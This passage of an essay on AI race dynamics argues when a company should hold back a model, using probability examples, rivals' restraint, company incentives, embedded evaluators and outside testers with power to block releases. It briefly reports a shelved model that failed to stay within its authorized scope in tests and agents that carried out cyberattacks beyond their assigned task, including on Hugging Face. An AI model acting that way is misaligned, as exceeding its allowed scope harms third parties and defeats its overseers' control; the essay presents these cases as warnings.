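Whether a company should hold back also depends on how likely its rivals are to follow. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company stays in front, 20% if it holds back alone and a careless one leads, and 5% if everybody slows down. The careful company should hold back if it thinks the chance that the others will follow is above two thirds. If staying in front also speeds everybody up, raising the 10% to 14%, that threshold falls to 40%.

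Amodei concedes part of this. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a successful company's safety practices, partly to attract staff who care about them. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent from behind. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi responds that if Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence induces others to race, and a company can set a good example from second place, then being in the lead isn't worth it, especially since he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

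Another problem is that any company can make this argument about the others. A company knows its own precautions in detail and its rivals' mostly by reputation, so each can easily believe it is the most careful, though at most one of five can be right. If each stays in the race because of that belief, the curse returns, with companies overestimating their own carefulness rather than a step's value. A company can test itself by asking whether it would still want to go ahead if its rivals would slow down when it did.

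### What can a company know about its rivals?

Counting the rivals with the same kind of model is fairly easy, and the correction can matter even if there are few. If a harmful release would do nine times as much harm as a beneficial one would do good, a company should be at least 90% confident that its model is beneficial before releasing it. A company whose tests are right 95% of the time could reach that threshold using its own results. If it supposes that one equally competent rival with the same kind of model has decided against releasing, its confidence falls to 50%.

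Companies can see each other's releases, so they know whether somebody has gone first. They see much less of what rivals do with unreleased models, which matters if the danger arises in training or internal use. Companies with similar tests will also tend to make the same mistakes, so restraint by four rivals may be only slightly stronger evidence of danger than restraint by one.

Money can distort all these estimates. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports a second justification for Anthropic's new policy. Under the old policy, reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. The new policy makes it easier for Anthropic to be honest, but it does so by removing much of what a declaration would have triggered.

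Caution has direct costs too. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" while Anthropic was under new pressure from investors. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and its valuation was $2 trillion on the first day before settling at around $1.3 trillion.

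Yet the incentive doesn't always favour going ahead. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares jumped on news of the pause. One day's trading is weak evidence about what investors want, and they may have liked the careful image more than the delay. A general slowdown could also suit whichever company is ahead when it begins. So a company's motives may bias its view of the risk in either direction, and an outsider can't assume it errs towards optimism.

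### Did anyone treat a rival's restraint as evidence in 2026?

According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to concentrate on safety, and said that this hurt it competitively. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained in November that the company had held the model back to meet its own safety standards. Shelving the model was ordinary caution, based on what OpenAI had learned about it.

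OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra gave its rivals evidence about their own models. Suppose another company has a model of similar ability and is 75% confident that releasing it would be beneficial. If the two models share all their risks, OpenAI's decision should lower that confidence to 50%. If there is a 50% chance that they share all their risks and a 50% chance that their risks are unrelated, it should fall to 64%. If GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved because of a mistake peculiar to its training, the rival's confidence should stay at 75%. To choose between these figures, the rival would need to know what went wrong, and OpenAI may not want to reveal how it trains its models.

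The clearest example of one company learning from another followed an accident at OpenAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons. AI systems were beginning to help build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task during a test, including one on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei argued that a more capable system behaving the same way could do far more damage. He treated a rival's failure as evidence about the dangers of all AI systems, including Anthropic's.

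An accident is easier to learn from than a decision not to act, because it happens in public and nobody has to guess the motive. When Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models, it also delayed early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News reports that Amodei called the six-week delay a proactive step that was not due to any security or safety risk. A rival that believes him should conclude that Anthropic wanted more time to prepare, and leave its own estimate of the danger unchanged.

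Companies did copy each other's precautions. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "a great idea" and promised to do the same, as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports. He added that pacing the frontier had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, which suggests Amodei's essay confirmed an opinion Altman already held.

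A company can copy a rival's precaution without revising its own estimate of risk. Copying may also achieve more than a private correction would, because a stricter bar prevents little harm when only one company adopts it. A company does far more good by announcing such a bar and persuading its rivals to match it than by quietly following it alone, provided the rivals actually match it.

### Can outsiders supply what a company can't see?

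Amodei wants the embedded evaluators to check whether a company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the way the company trains them. In his November essay he says that Anthropic has begun working with them. In *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, complain that without shared standards, a company that slows down alone can't tell whether the others are doing the same. The embedded evaluators address that complaint.

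Evaluators who worked at several companies could do more. They might learn that two companies had shelved similar models for the same reason and warn a third that was about to release one, without disclosing the details. The third company would then know that others had held back, instead of having to reason about a hypothetical case, which people find hard. Companies would have to agree to this, though, and they might worry about their trade secrets.

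The Altman and Brockman essay proposes that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence and require proof of adequate safeguards before anyone crosses the next threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text, along with other tests. A common measure would help a company judge whether a rival's shelved model resembled its own. But according to Diario TI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. The essay does not specify who would check that companies respected the limits.

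Diario TI reports that Amodei wants public agencies or licensed third parties to test models and to have the legal power to block their training or release. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

Giving an outsider the power to block releases changes the situation more than any amount of careful reasoning inside a company, because no company could then release a model on its own judgment alone. Suppose the first release settles the outcome, five naive companies judge as well as the scientists, and one independent tester, who is right 90% of the time, can block all of them. The chance that a harmful model gets out falls from 76% to about 8%, while the chance of missing a beneficial one rises from 0.1% to 10%. A tester who relied on the companies' own results would add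 much less protection.

The law would also have to cover every company. If one of the five is outside the tester's authority, the chance that a harmful model is released is about 30%, because that company can release one alone. Partly for this reason, Amodei's September plan asks democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones, though he also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. A company that accepts that condition will slow down only as far as it thinks its lead allows, so it has to estimate its lead as well as the danger.
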